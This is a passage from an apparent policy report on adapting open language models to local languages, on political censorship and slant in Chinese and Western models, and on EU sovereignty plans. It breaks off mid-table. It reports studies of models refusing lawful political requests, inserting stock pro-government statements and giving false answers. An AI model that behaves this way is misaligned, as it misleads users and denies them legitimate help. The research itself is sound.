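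Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost, which isn't quite right. Amharic often expresses in one word what English says in several, so an Amharic translation has fewer words. If it had 30 per cent fewer, the same text would take 7.36 × 0.7, or about 5.2, times as many tokens as in English. *The Token Tax* (2025) also overstates the cost by assuming that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), the cost would only about double.

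It is unclear whether extra tokens also make the answers worse. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites Lundin and colleagues, who found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy in 16 African languages. Somide found no such link for GPT-4o in 15 languages. Amharic had by far the highest ratio but an average score of 59 per cent, while Wolof had a low ratio and scored 37 per cent. The amount of training text probably matters more. But Amharic was the only language in that comparison with a non-Latin script, so the result is weak evidence about the languages that tokenizers split most.

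### The adaptation recipe

The base model that performs best in the target language before adaptation isn't always the right one to choose. On Yu and colleagues' African-language tests, Gemma 3 12B initially scored 54.8 and Qwen 3 8B scored 33.5. After the same training, both scored about 59, although Gemma remained better at translation. The researchers conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than its initial performance in the languages.

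The next step is to extend or replace the vocabulary. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving more of the vocabulary to neglected languages cut their token counts by 15 to 30 per cent. A model stores a list of numbers for every token, so each new token needs starting values. *Semantic Aware Linear Transfer by Recycling Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2025) takes them from another model that already knows the target language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, adds a separate warm-up stage before the main training whenever it changes the vocabulary. Some developers keep the original vocabulary to avoid disturbing what the base model has learned.

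The next step is continued pretraining on local text. A model trained only on this text tends to lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers mix in material like the original training data. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), from India, suggests starting with 25 per cent old data and 75 per cent new, then adjusting the shares if the model forgets too much. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to guess what the old data looked like.

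Yu and colleagues added about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese, Arabic, computer code and mathematics. They also had GPT-4.1 translate English web pages and maths problems into 17 African languages. To keep the larger languages from dominating, they capped each at about a billion tokens and repeated the text of the smaller ones up to five times. They tested the mixture on Gemma 3 12B. With web text alone, the model's score on African-language maths fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its general knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. With code, maths and the translations added, the scores were 30.9 and 48.5.

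A model that has only had continued pretraining can continue a text but may not answer a question properly. Developers fix this by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on the newest models from the government-funded programme AI Singapore, describes combining this fine-tuning with distillation. The model being trained writes an answer, a much larger Nvidia model rates the possible tokens at each point, and training makes the smaller model more likely to produce the tokens rated highly.

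The last step is testing, where translated tests can mislead. Takase and Honda point out that MMLU, an English test that researchers often translate, contains questions about American history and law. A model can do well on them in Japanese without knowing much about Japan. SEA-HELM, the test suite for SEA-LION, uses material written in the local language where possible, and native speakers help plan and build it. In one part, the model must say how to respond to situations that a person in the Philippines might face.

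### Twenty African languages

Yu and colleagues trained several base models on about 25 billion tokens each, using up to 64 H100 chips. The African-language scores average seven kinds of task, including maths, reading and translation. The English scores leave out translation.

| Base model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
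| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

The two Qwen models gained far more than the others, although Llama and the smaller Gemma model had started from similar scores in African languages. Llama improved in those languages but lost a tenth of its English score, while Qwen 3 8B lost nothing in English.

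This was cheap by the standards of AI. For Qwen 3 8B, the rule of thumb gives

6 × 8 billion × 25 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations,

about an eighth of the amount that a developer would have to report under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The researchers' chips ran at about a third of their top speed, so one H100 would need roughly 1,000 hours, which costs about $2,000 at Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour. The real bill would be higher. Qwen's tokenizer probably cuts African text into more pieces than the Gemma tokenizer that the researchers used for counting, and they also had to pay for trial runs, data and translations. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Hong Kong's Votee AI, told Gordon that training its Cantonese model cost around $250,000.

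### The SEA-LION models

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier generation of AI Singapore's models for Southeast Asia. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore built earlier versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and trained one Gemma version on about 500 billion extra tokens and a Qwen version on 100 billion. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3. So AI Singapore doesn't depend on any one supplier, although it has to repeat the extra training whenever it changes the base model.

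AI Singapore trained the smaller of the new models, which has 30 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens. This took 114 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. It trained the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, on only 33.5 billion tokens, but this took 187 hours on the same number of chips. Fine-tuning and distillation took another 12 hours for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. A score of zero on SEA-HELM means a model did no better than guessing.

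| Language | 30B, before | 30B, after | 120B, before | 120B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| All seven | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

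The larger model gained three times as many points from less than a quarter of the text, so the amount of text can't be the main reason for the difference. The larger model may have had more room to learn, or the longer distillation may have helped. AI Singapore's published scores compare only the finished models, so they don't separate the effect of the local text from that of Nvidia's teacher model.

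*SEA-LION-v4.8* attributes the gain in Filipino to what the model learned from other languages, because the continued pretraining included no Filipino. But the fine-tuning examples included Filipino, which may be a simpler explanation.

AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. The larger model is now much better at Tamil, but it is still slow and expensive to run in that language.

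### Would it be better to train from scratch?

A developer who trains a model from scratch can design the tokenizer and choose all the data. An Indian company did this for Chariot-1, which it launched in November 2026 for English and ten Indian languages. *India's AI Push* (Gupta, 2026) reports the company's claim that its method cuts the number of tokens for Indian languages by a factor of up to 2.5, but gives no baseline. If the baseline is a tokenizer like Qwen2.5's, the ratio for Bengali could fall from 4.5 to 1.8, which is still slightly worse than GPT-4o's.

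*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that adapting an existing model to Portuguese worked much better than training one from scratch. It compared two models with the same design and 1.1 billion parameters. The one adapted from TinyLlama, a small model trained mainly on English, scored 27.1, while the one trained from scratch scored 11.7 despite using twice as much Portuguese text (120 billion tokens). The total training costs weren't equal, because TinyLlama had already been trained on a trillion tokens, but the Portuguese developers got that training for free. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) includes the base model's training in the cost and still finds continued pretraining in Portuguese cost-effective.

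*ATLAS* (2025) compares adapting an existing model with training one from scratch when the new developer uses the same amount of computing for each. It used models with 2 billion parameters in eight languages. The adapted model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The study also finds that the computing needed to reach that point grows with the 1.65th power of a model's size, which means the number of tokens grows with the 0.65th power. A model with 8 billion parameters, four times as large, would therefore need about 2.5 times as many tokens, or 350 to 700 billion. The study measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did useful tasks. The adapted model was also built on a research model, and a base as strong as Qwen 3 would probably keep it ahead for longer.

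Most languages have too little text for this to be a real choice. Yu and colleagues found about 19 billion tokens in total for their 20 African languages. A developer with 350 million tokens of Zulu would have to repeat them more than 400 times to reach even 144 billion.

Takase and Honda dispute that adapting a model takes any less computing than training one from scratch. They compared Japanese models from many developers, plotting scores on questions about Japanese culture against the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text. Adapted models and models trained from scratch fell along roughly the same line, so the same amount of computing on Japanese text produced about as much cultural knowledge either way. The fit was loose, and the models differed in many other respects. Both researchers work for CyberAgent, a Japanese company.

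Their result may well be right about cultural knowledge, but the two methods still differ in cost for a hospital that also needs arithmetic and English. The developer of a model trained from scratch has to pay to train it in those skills too, whereas Qwen already has them and is free to download.

### Closed models, and newer open ones

The published SEA-LION results compare the models only with Nvidia's. For African languages, a rough comparison with a closed model is possible, because Somide lists scores for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on three of the tests that Yu and colleagues used. The table gives averages for the 11 languages that both sets of results cover.

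| Test | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 14B, adapted | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17 | 45 | 58 |
| General knowledge | 40 | 52 | 66 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 43 | 49 | 70 |

The prompts were different, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but these gaps are between 13 and 21 points. The best adapted model of January 2026 was still behind a closed model that was 17 months older. Much of the difference is probably due to size, since a model with 14 billion parameters is very small by frontier standards. But the usual estimates of a three- to eight-month lag don't apply to someone who runs a small open model in Yoruba. Newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 are probably further ahead.

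General open models are also improving. Without adaptation, Qwen 3 4B scored 31.5 on the African tests, and its successor, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored 46.0. Adaptation added 23 points to the older model's score, raising it to 54.9, but only 11 points to the newer model's, raising it to 57.1. The adapted older model still scored nine points higher than the unadapted newer one. But if the next general model improved by another 14.5 points, it would outscore both adapted models without any local training.

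A larger general model can outperform a smaller adapted one. Gemma 3 27B scored 60.7 without adaptation, two points more than the adapted Gemma 3 12B. Someone with enough memory to run the larger model could use it instead of the local version, although the adapted Qwen 3 14B scored higher than both.

The advantage should last longest in languages that big developers neglect. Yu and colleagues tested Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the 20 languages they first trained on. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 32.3 in these five before adaptation and 32.0 afterwards, so training on other African languages hadn't helped. When the researchers added 30 more languages to the training text, including these five, the score rose to 48.6. Newer general models aren't always better at such languages. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 17 in Tamil, five points below the older Nemotron 3 Nano.

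A local developer can also adapt each new base model as it comes out. Adapting a small one costs a few thousand dollars, which a university can afford, but this works only as long as someone keeps publishing new base models.

### What can go wrong

Training on local text can damage a model's reasoning, even in the local language. Takase and Honda tested a version of Qwen2.5-32B that a Japanese company had adapted. The adaptation raised the model's score on one set of questions about Japan from 49.9 to 70.5, but lowered its score on maths problems in Japanese from 76.0 to 32.8. The adapted model solved 91 per cent of the same problems in English, so it could still do the maths. Something about working or answering in Japanese probably caused the errors. A buyer who looked only at the questions about Japan would have missed this. Swallow, an adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B, improved on both questions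 about Japan and maths in Japanese.

Adapting a model to local languages can raise or lower its safety scores. SEA-HELM tests whether a model recognizes prompts and answers that are unsafe or culturally inappropriate. The larger SEA-LION model's score rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil but fell from 55 to 49 in Indonesian and from 45 to 42 in Filipino. The smaller model's score fell from 57 to 46 in Thai. An Indonesian ministry that cared only about safety might do better with Nvidia's original model, at least by this test.

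Bad data is a constant problem for small languages because so little data is available. Yu and colleagues began with a billion pairs of translated sentences and kept only 4 million after filtering for quality. Adding even the filtered pairs to their best mixture lowered the larger Gemma model's maths score from 30.9 to 29.6. They suspect that larger models are more sensitive to poor data.

Test questions can also get into the training text, and the model may then memorise the answers. Many of these tests have been public for years. Comparing a model's scores before and after adaptation helps a little, since any questions the base model had already seen could raise both scores, but it doesn't help if the questions are in the new local text. A milder problem is training on material similar to the test. Yu and colleagues included translated maths problems with worked solutions in their training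 data, and maths was one of the subjects in which Qwen improved most. The model may really have become better at maths, but the gain is a poor guide to its performance in subjects without similar training material. AI Singapore also helped to create the test that it uses to judge its own models.

### Scores and users

A model can improve greatly in a language and still be too weak to be useful. The larger SEA-LION model's Burmese score rose sixfold, but only to 31, less than half its score in Indonesian. Yu and colleagues' models come without instruction tuning, so someone else has to add it before the clinic in Addis Ababa can ask them questions directly. Suitable examples for this tuning are scarce in African languages.

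The tests also leave out much of what decides whether people adopt a model. They don't measure how long a Tamil speaker waits for an answer, or whether the model understands a student who mixes English terms into Bengali, as teachers routinely do when they teach programming in Bengali. Better knowledge of Japan doesn't show whose values a model's answers reflect. Most people can use a free closed chatbot instead, which may be better at their language.

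Ting told Gordon that governments, the most likely customers for such models, don't need the most powerful ones. He has an interest in saying this because he sells to governments, but he may be right about routine work such as sorting letters. A ministry could test this by giving staff an adapted model and a general one for the same letters, counting each model's mistakes, and checking six months later which one staff still use.

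## Whose values an open model carries, and whether communities can change them

A model can handle Thai correspondence well and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. Researchers have found political censorship in the downloadable weights of Chinese models, and a political slant in Western ones. People who have the weights can train much of the censorship out. They can also shift a model towards a particular group's opinions, but deciding who speaks for the group is harder.

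### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

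Some answers were false, which was worse than a refusal. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The error might reflect censorship or just limited knowledge, since three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023.

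Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before they open to the public. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused the fewest questions, came out before the rules took effect. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important cause of the gap but say their study can't prove it.

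*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test. The test used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
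| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The American models also gave more cautious answers about China, perhaps because activism there can be dangerous for the user.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests to express a view, even when the view supported the government. They refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for the government and 54 per cent of requests to mobilize people in support of it. They refused 42 per cent of requests to criticize the government and 66 per cent of requests to mobilize people against it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a lot of criticism but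 deleted posts that might lead people to organize. The models seem less selective than those censors, since they often refused plain criticism even though three of the four could correctly label it as non-mobilizing 95 per cent of the time.

None of these rates describes ordinary use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a much wider range of topics and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5 per cent of prompts in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. A journalist who covers China would still run into the censorship every day, though an accountant might never notice it.

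### Does it depend on the language?

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The announcement is hardly neutral, since it also quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

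Language mattered more for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that, on a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Just Security claims CAISI has found that each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with the party's positions, in English as well as Mandarin. The Kimi results don't fit that claim, since the model was about as censored as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and less censored in English.

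*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost the opposite. Its testers put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot includes the model and any filters its provider runs on the server. DeepSeek's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

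Users can also get the Chinese government's views without asking about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models repeated China's official positions, sometimes without discussing the other country at all.

### What is in the downloaded file

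When people run a model on their own machines, the provider's filters no longer apply, so only the weights and how they run them matter. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) studied the censorship in DeepSeek R1's weights. The researchers began with an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, but an OpenAI model also rejected about 83 per cent of them, many because they were harmful by anyone's standards. Their final set therefore includes only prompts that R1 censored and three other models classified as safe, about 10,030 in total, all in English.

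R1 refused outright in only 2.7 per cent of these cases. In the other 97.3 per cent it gave a stock statement in praise of China or its policies. Either way, it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before an answer. (Every prompt in the set is one that R1 censored, so these figures don't show how often it censors.)

The host can still affect how a model answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 departed from a group of mostly Western models on 100 China-related questions, but the version on Amazon's cloud did not. If the weights were the same, Amazon's set-up may explain the difference. For instance, making R1 reason before every answer might avoid the stock statements.

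The censorship in Chinese models seems to come at least partly from deliberate training, not only from Chinese web text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. When the researchers made the earlier version match the later one on harmless topics, the match carried over to everything except China-sensitive topics. Meta's Llama 2 showed no such exception.

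### The slant of Western models

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was in a new conversation. This method avoids asking models about their politics directly, which tends to give unstable answers.

Buyl and colleagues, who don't treat any position as neutral, tested models from late 2024. Western models assessed people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favorably. Chinese models assessed critics of China particularly harshly. The American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, so Western models don't share a single set of values. The same model's assessments also changed with the language used.

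Western models can even pick up Beijing's views. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Developers everywhere train on Chinese text that includes state media, so a government can influence a foreign closed model without authority over its developer.

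Refusing to discuss a subject is more serious than describing it with a slant. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China, although the critical claims appear in mainstream reporting and human rights documents. The drop was under 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the critical claims (83 per cent) than with those involving harmless ones (70 per cent).

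*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to build such priorities into a model "value-encoding power" and points out that this power stays mostly with the model's creators even when the model is open. Whether others can take it from them depends on how well the values survive further training.

### Inheriting the censorship, or training it out

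The evidence conflicts on whether models inherit censorship from the model they are distilled from. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues for the finding that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the full R1 model, which blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, and cites a study that found much more censorship in small models distilled from R1. But those small models started out as Alibaba's Qwen models, so some of their censorship may have come from Alibaba.

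The American company CTGT got a different result when it trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model didn't inherit the censorship. CTGT tested both models with 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's said that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT did this research itself, on a single pair of models.

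The training examples probably explain much of the disagreement. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers about option pricing gets few of its answers about Xinjiang. Fine-tuning is more likely to carry over the censorship, because the new model starts with all of the old one's weights. A ministry that fine-tunes Qwen on tax letters has no reason to expect the censorship to disappear.

Removing the censorship from DeepSeek's R1 takes deliberate work. For its version of the model, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It then trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, judged by people and other models, and claims that mathematics and reasoning didn't suffer.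 Other groups have found and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that R1's censorship can be removed but isn't "a thin detachable mask".

Perplexity named its version after the year of American independence and hasn't disclosed exactly where it got the new answers. Their source may not matter much for the killings around Tiananmen Square, because the main facts are well documented. But on Taiwan's status, the company had to choose a position or a way of presenting several. This replaced the original developer's judgment with Perplexity's and gave users in Jakarta no more say.

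### Training on a community's preferences

A community that wants a model to reflect its judgments can ask a sample of members to choose between pairs of answers, fine-tune the model to favour the chosen ones, and test it on members whose choices were not used in training. Without that test, the community can't tell whether the model has only memorized the first group's choices.

For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers. If a model writes two answers that both favour individual freedom, someone who cares more about tradition can't express that by choosing between them. The researchers therefore prompted models to write deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000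 comparisons, which they published as the Community Alignment dataset. Methods trained on these varied answers learned people's differing preferences significantly better. But the dataset samples people by country, so it may not represent each of the many communities in a country the size of India.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on American survey answers to predict the opinions of groups defined by traits such as age, religion or party. This cut the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46 per cent compared with other methods, and it also worked for groups and surveys left out of the training. If 60 per cent of a group supported a policy and another method predicted 40 per cent, a gap 46 per cent smaller would mean a prediction of about 49 per cent.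 But this training teaches a model to predict a group's opinions, which does not mean the model carries the group's values.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They found that models fine-tuned on the ratings of different social groups behaved differently. Men rated the same answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, so a developer who collected ratings mostly from men would get a model with a looser standard for toxicity.

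Researchers kept control of all three projects, whereas Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control within the community. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022. Te Hiku used the recordings and open-source software to build a system that transcribes speech. It didn't publish the recordings. Its licence is based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Because the system only transcribes speech, this is evidence about controlling data, not about changing a chatbot's values. The project also shows that a community may want to use open tools but keep its data closed, since anyone could use published recordings, or a published model trained on them, against its wishes.

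### Who speaks for the community?

Te Hiku could rely on trust it had built as a local broadcaster. Most groups have no such obvious representative, and the people who volunteer to rate answers may be younger, richer or more political than the rest of the group.

Even a perfect sample leaves a problem for minorities, because ordinary preference training exaggerates majorities. Suppose a share s of members prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out giving each equally often. With a common method called direct preference optimization, a fully trained model would give A rather than B with odds of

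(s ÷ (1 − s))^(1/β) to 1,

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. If 70 per cent prefer A and β is 1, the odds are 2.3 to 1, the same as among the members. At 0.1, a common setting, they are about 4,800 to 1. The other 30 per cent would almost never see the answer they prefer. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes in this direction.

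Developers can limit the damage by keeping disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues found that doing so reduced toxic answers about 53 per cent more than using the majority vote did. A community could also train several versions, or have the model describe the disagreement, which is probably better for questions on which its members are seriously divided.

### When does local alignment become censorship?

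The same techniques would let a ministry train its own list of forbidden topics into a model. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) distinguishes correcting a cultural bias from training a model to reflect the demands of the party-state. Both aims can appear in a single test. CMMLU, a widely used Chinese benchmark, covers literature and traffic rules, but its "security study" section includes questions about the military.

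The refusals that Liu and colleagues measured reflect censorship rather than local values. It is hard to think of a Chinese custom that forbids a peaceful rally in support of the government, but a government that fears any independent organizing has an obvious reason to forbid one. Elected governments would present harder cases. If most people in a country wanted a model to refuse jokes about religion, a ministry that required this could fairly say it was following local values, though comedians could also fairly call it censorship. It would help if the ministry published the rules and people could use a different model. China's rules, by contrast, require companies to screen out forbidden content for everyone.

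### Could closed models offer the same through settings?

A closed chatbot can follow written instructions about a community's customs, and some developers also sell fine-tuning. If a school wants polite forms of address and local examples, half a page of instructions may be enough, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require the school to have its own chips.

Instructions change a model's opinions less than fine-tuning does. Suh and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning than from describing the group to the model in a prompt, among other methods. The developer of a closed model also decides which values customers may change and can replace the model, so a community would have to repeat its tests after every update. If the model evaded a question, the community couldn't tell whether the weights or a filter on the server were responsible. Open weights are therefore most useful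 to groups whose views the developer, or the developer's government, dislikes.

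## European sovereignty strategies built on open models

In 2026, European governments cared more about whether somebody abroad could cut off their access to a model than about the model's values. On 3 June the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, published a package of plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* describes how, nine days later, the abrupt suspension of a leading American model gave Europeans an example of this risk. In its plans, the Commission promises some help for open models, and several European countries had already started building their own.

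### The Open Source Strategy

According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Commission takes this figure from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It covers too many different things to be a good guide to AI, and the figures for cloud computing are more useful. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies have over 70 per cent.

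The Commission promises to support the development of open-source AI models and to prioritise open-source software in publicly funded AI computing centres, but it doesn't commit to building any particular model. Its clearest adoption target, 30 million active users by 2030, is for office tools, messaging and email. It also wants Europe to keep its own copies of the most critical source code and software packages. Adding model weights to those copies would cost little and would protect users if Hugging Face became unavailable, but the Commission doesn't mention weights there.

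It defines open source as software whose source code is available under a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's rules. Yet one of its European success stories is Mistral, whose open models are only open-weight.

The Commission estimates that the strategy needs €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years, but nobody has budgeted the money. In the same document, it estimates that chips need €120 billion, data centres €200 billion and other cloud and AI projects €100 billion, so open source accounts for about 0.5% of the total. Under its current long-term budget, the EU has allocated €800 million to open source, including the OpenEuroLLM model project. The Commission admits that this spending was not focused enough on sustaining projects afterwards.

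None of this is binding, because a Commission communication isn't a law. Member states will discuss progress every year, and the Commission will report to the European Parliament every three years.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would speed up the building of data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years. It would also make public bodies assess, on a four-level scale, how much sovereignty they need before they buy a cloud service. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

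| Level | Main requirements | Share the Commission expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps equipment and customer data there, unless the public body decides otherwise | 70% |
| 2 | Staff also work in the EU; a foreign owner is allowed if the provider can stop it from reading data or disrupting the service | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission makes an exception for a country; staff are EU citizens | 9% |
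| 4 | No foreign control over the provider or over the development of its software | 1% |

*Cloud*, an article in Germany's digital-magazin, gives the first three shares as proportions of government data. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives the last as a proportion of public services. The shares are rough working assumptions, but they suggest that American-owned companies could keep competing for about 90 per cent of the work. At level 1, data held by these companies would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

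Hardware is outside the scope of the levels, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia's chips.

The levels rate cloud services, and it is unclear how they would apply to a model that runs on one. At levels 2 and 3, the provider must have foreign security-relevant software audited and plan how to replace it. At level 4, no foreign company may control how a software component is designed, maintained or developed. If model weights count as software, Kimi K3 on a French company's servers would probably fail level 4, even though Moonshot would have no access to that copy. Switzerland's Apertus might fail too, since Switzerland isn't in the EU. A European host would have a better case with Apertus, because it could use the published code and data recipes to take over the model's development.

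Besides price, buyers would also have to consider "Union added value", meaning a bid's contribution to Europe's cloud and AI industry. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) says this applies to AI as well as cloud services. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the procurement rules would cover public authorities and EU bodies but not publicly owned utilities. Under another article of the act, headed "open source first", public bodies are to encourage open-source components. Mondaq notes that they could still weigh function, security and cost, so a ministry could buy a closed model if it showed the model was better or cheaper for the job.

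The act would provide very little money itself. The Commission expects operational spending of €9.3 million from 2028 to 2034, plus staff costs, and wants other EU programmes to pay for the large projects.

In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report in November. They warn of "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A cloud company could, for example, look for the member state that interprets a level most loosely. The negotiators want a common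 list of which sectors need which level, and want to require private companies in critical sectors to assess their needs as well, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Parliament as a whole hasn't adopted these positions.

The cost of switching, much of which hospitals and town halls would pay, may become a larger issue in the negotiations. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) includes a negative opinion on the Commission's analysis and a second opinion that let the work proceed. The board, which reviews such analyses inside the Commission, asked for the main table of costs and benefits to include switching costs.

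### Four routes to a European model

The table compares four projects, mostly by what their developers and funders announced in 2025.

| | Apertus | PLLuM | Mistral | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Public, trained from scratch | Public, adapted from existing models | Private company | Pooled European project |
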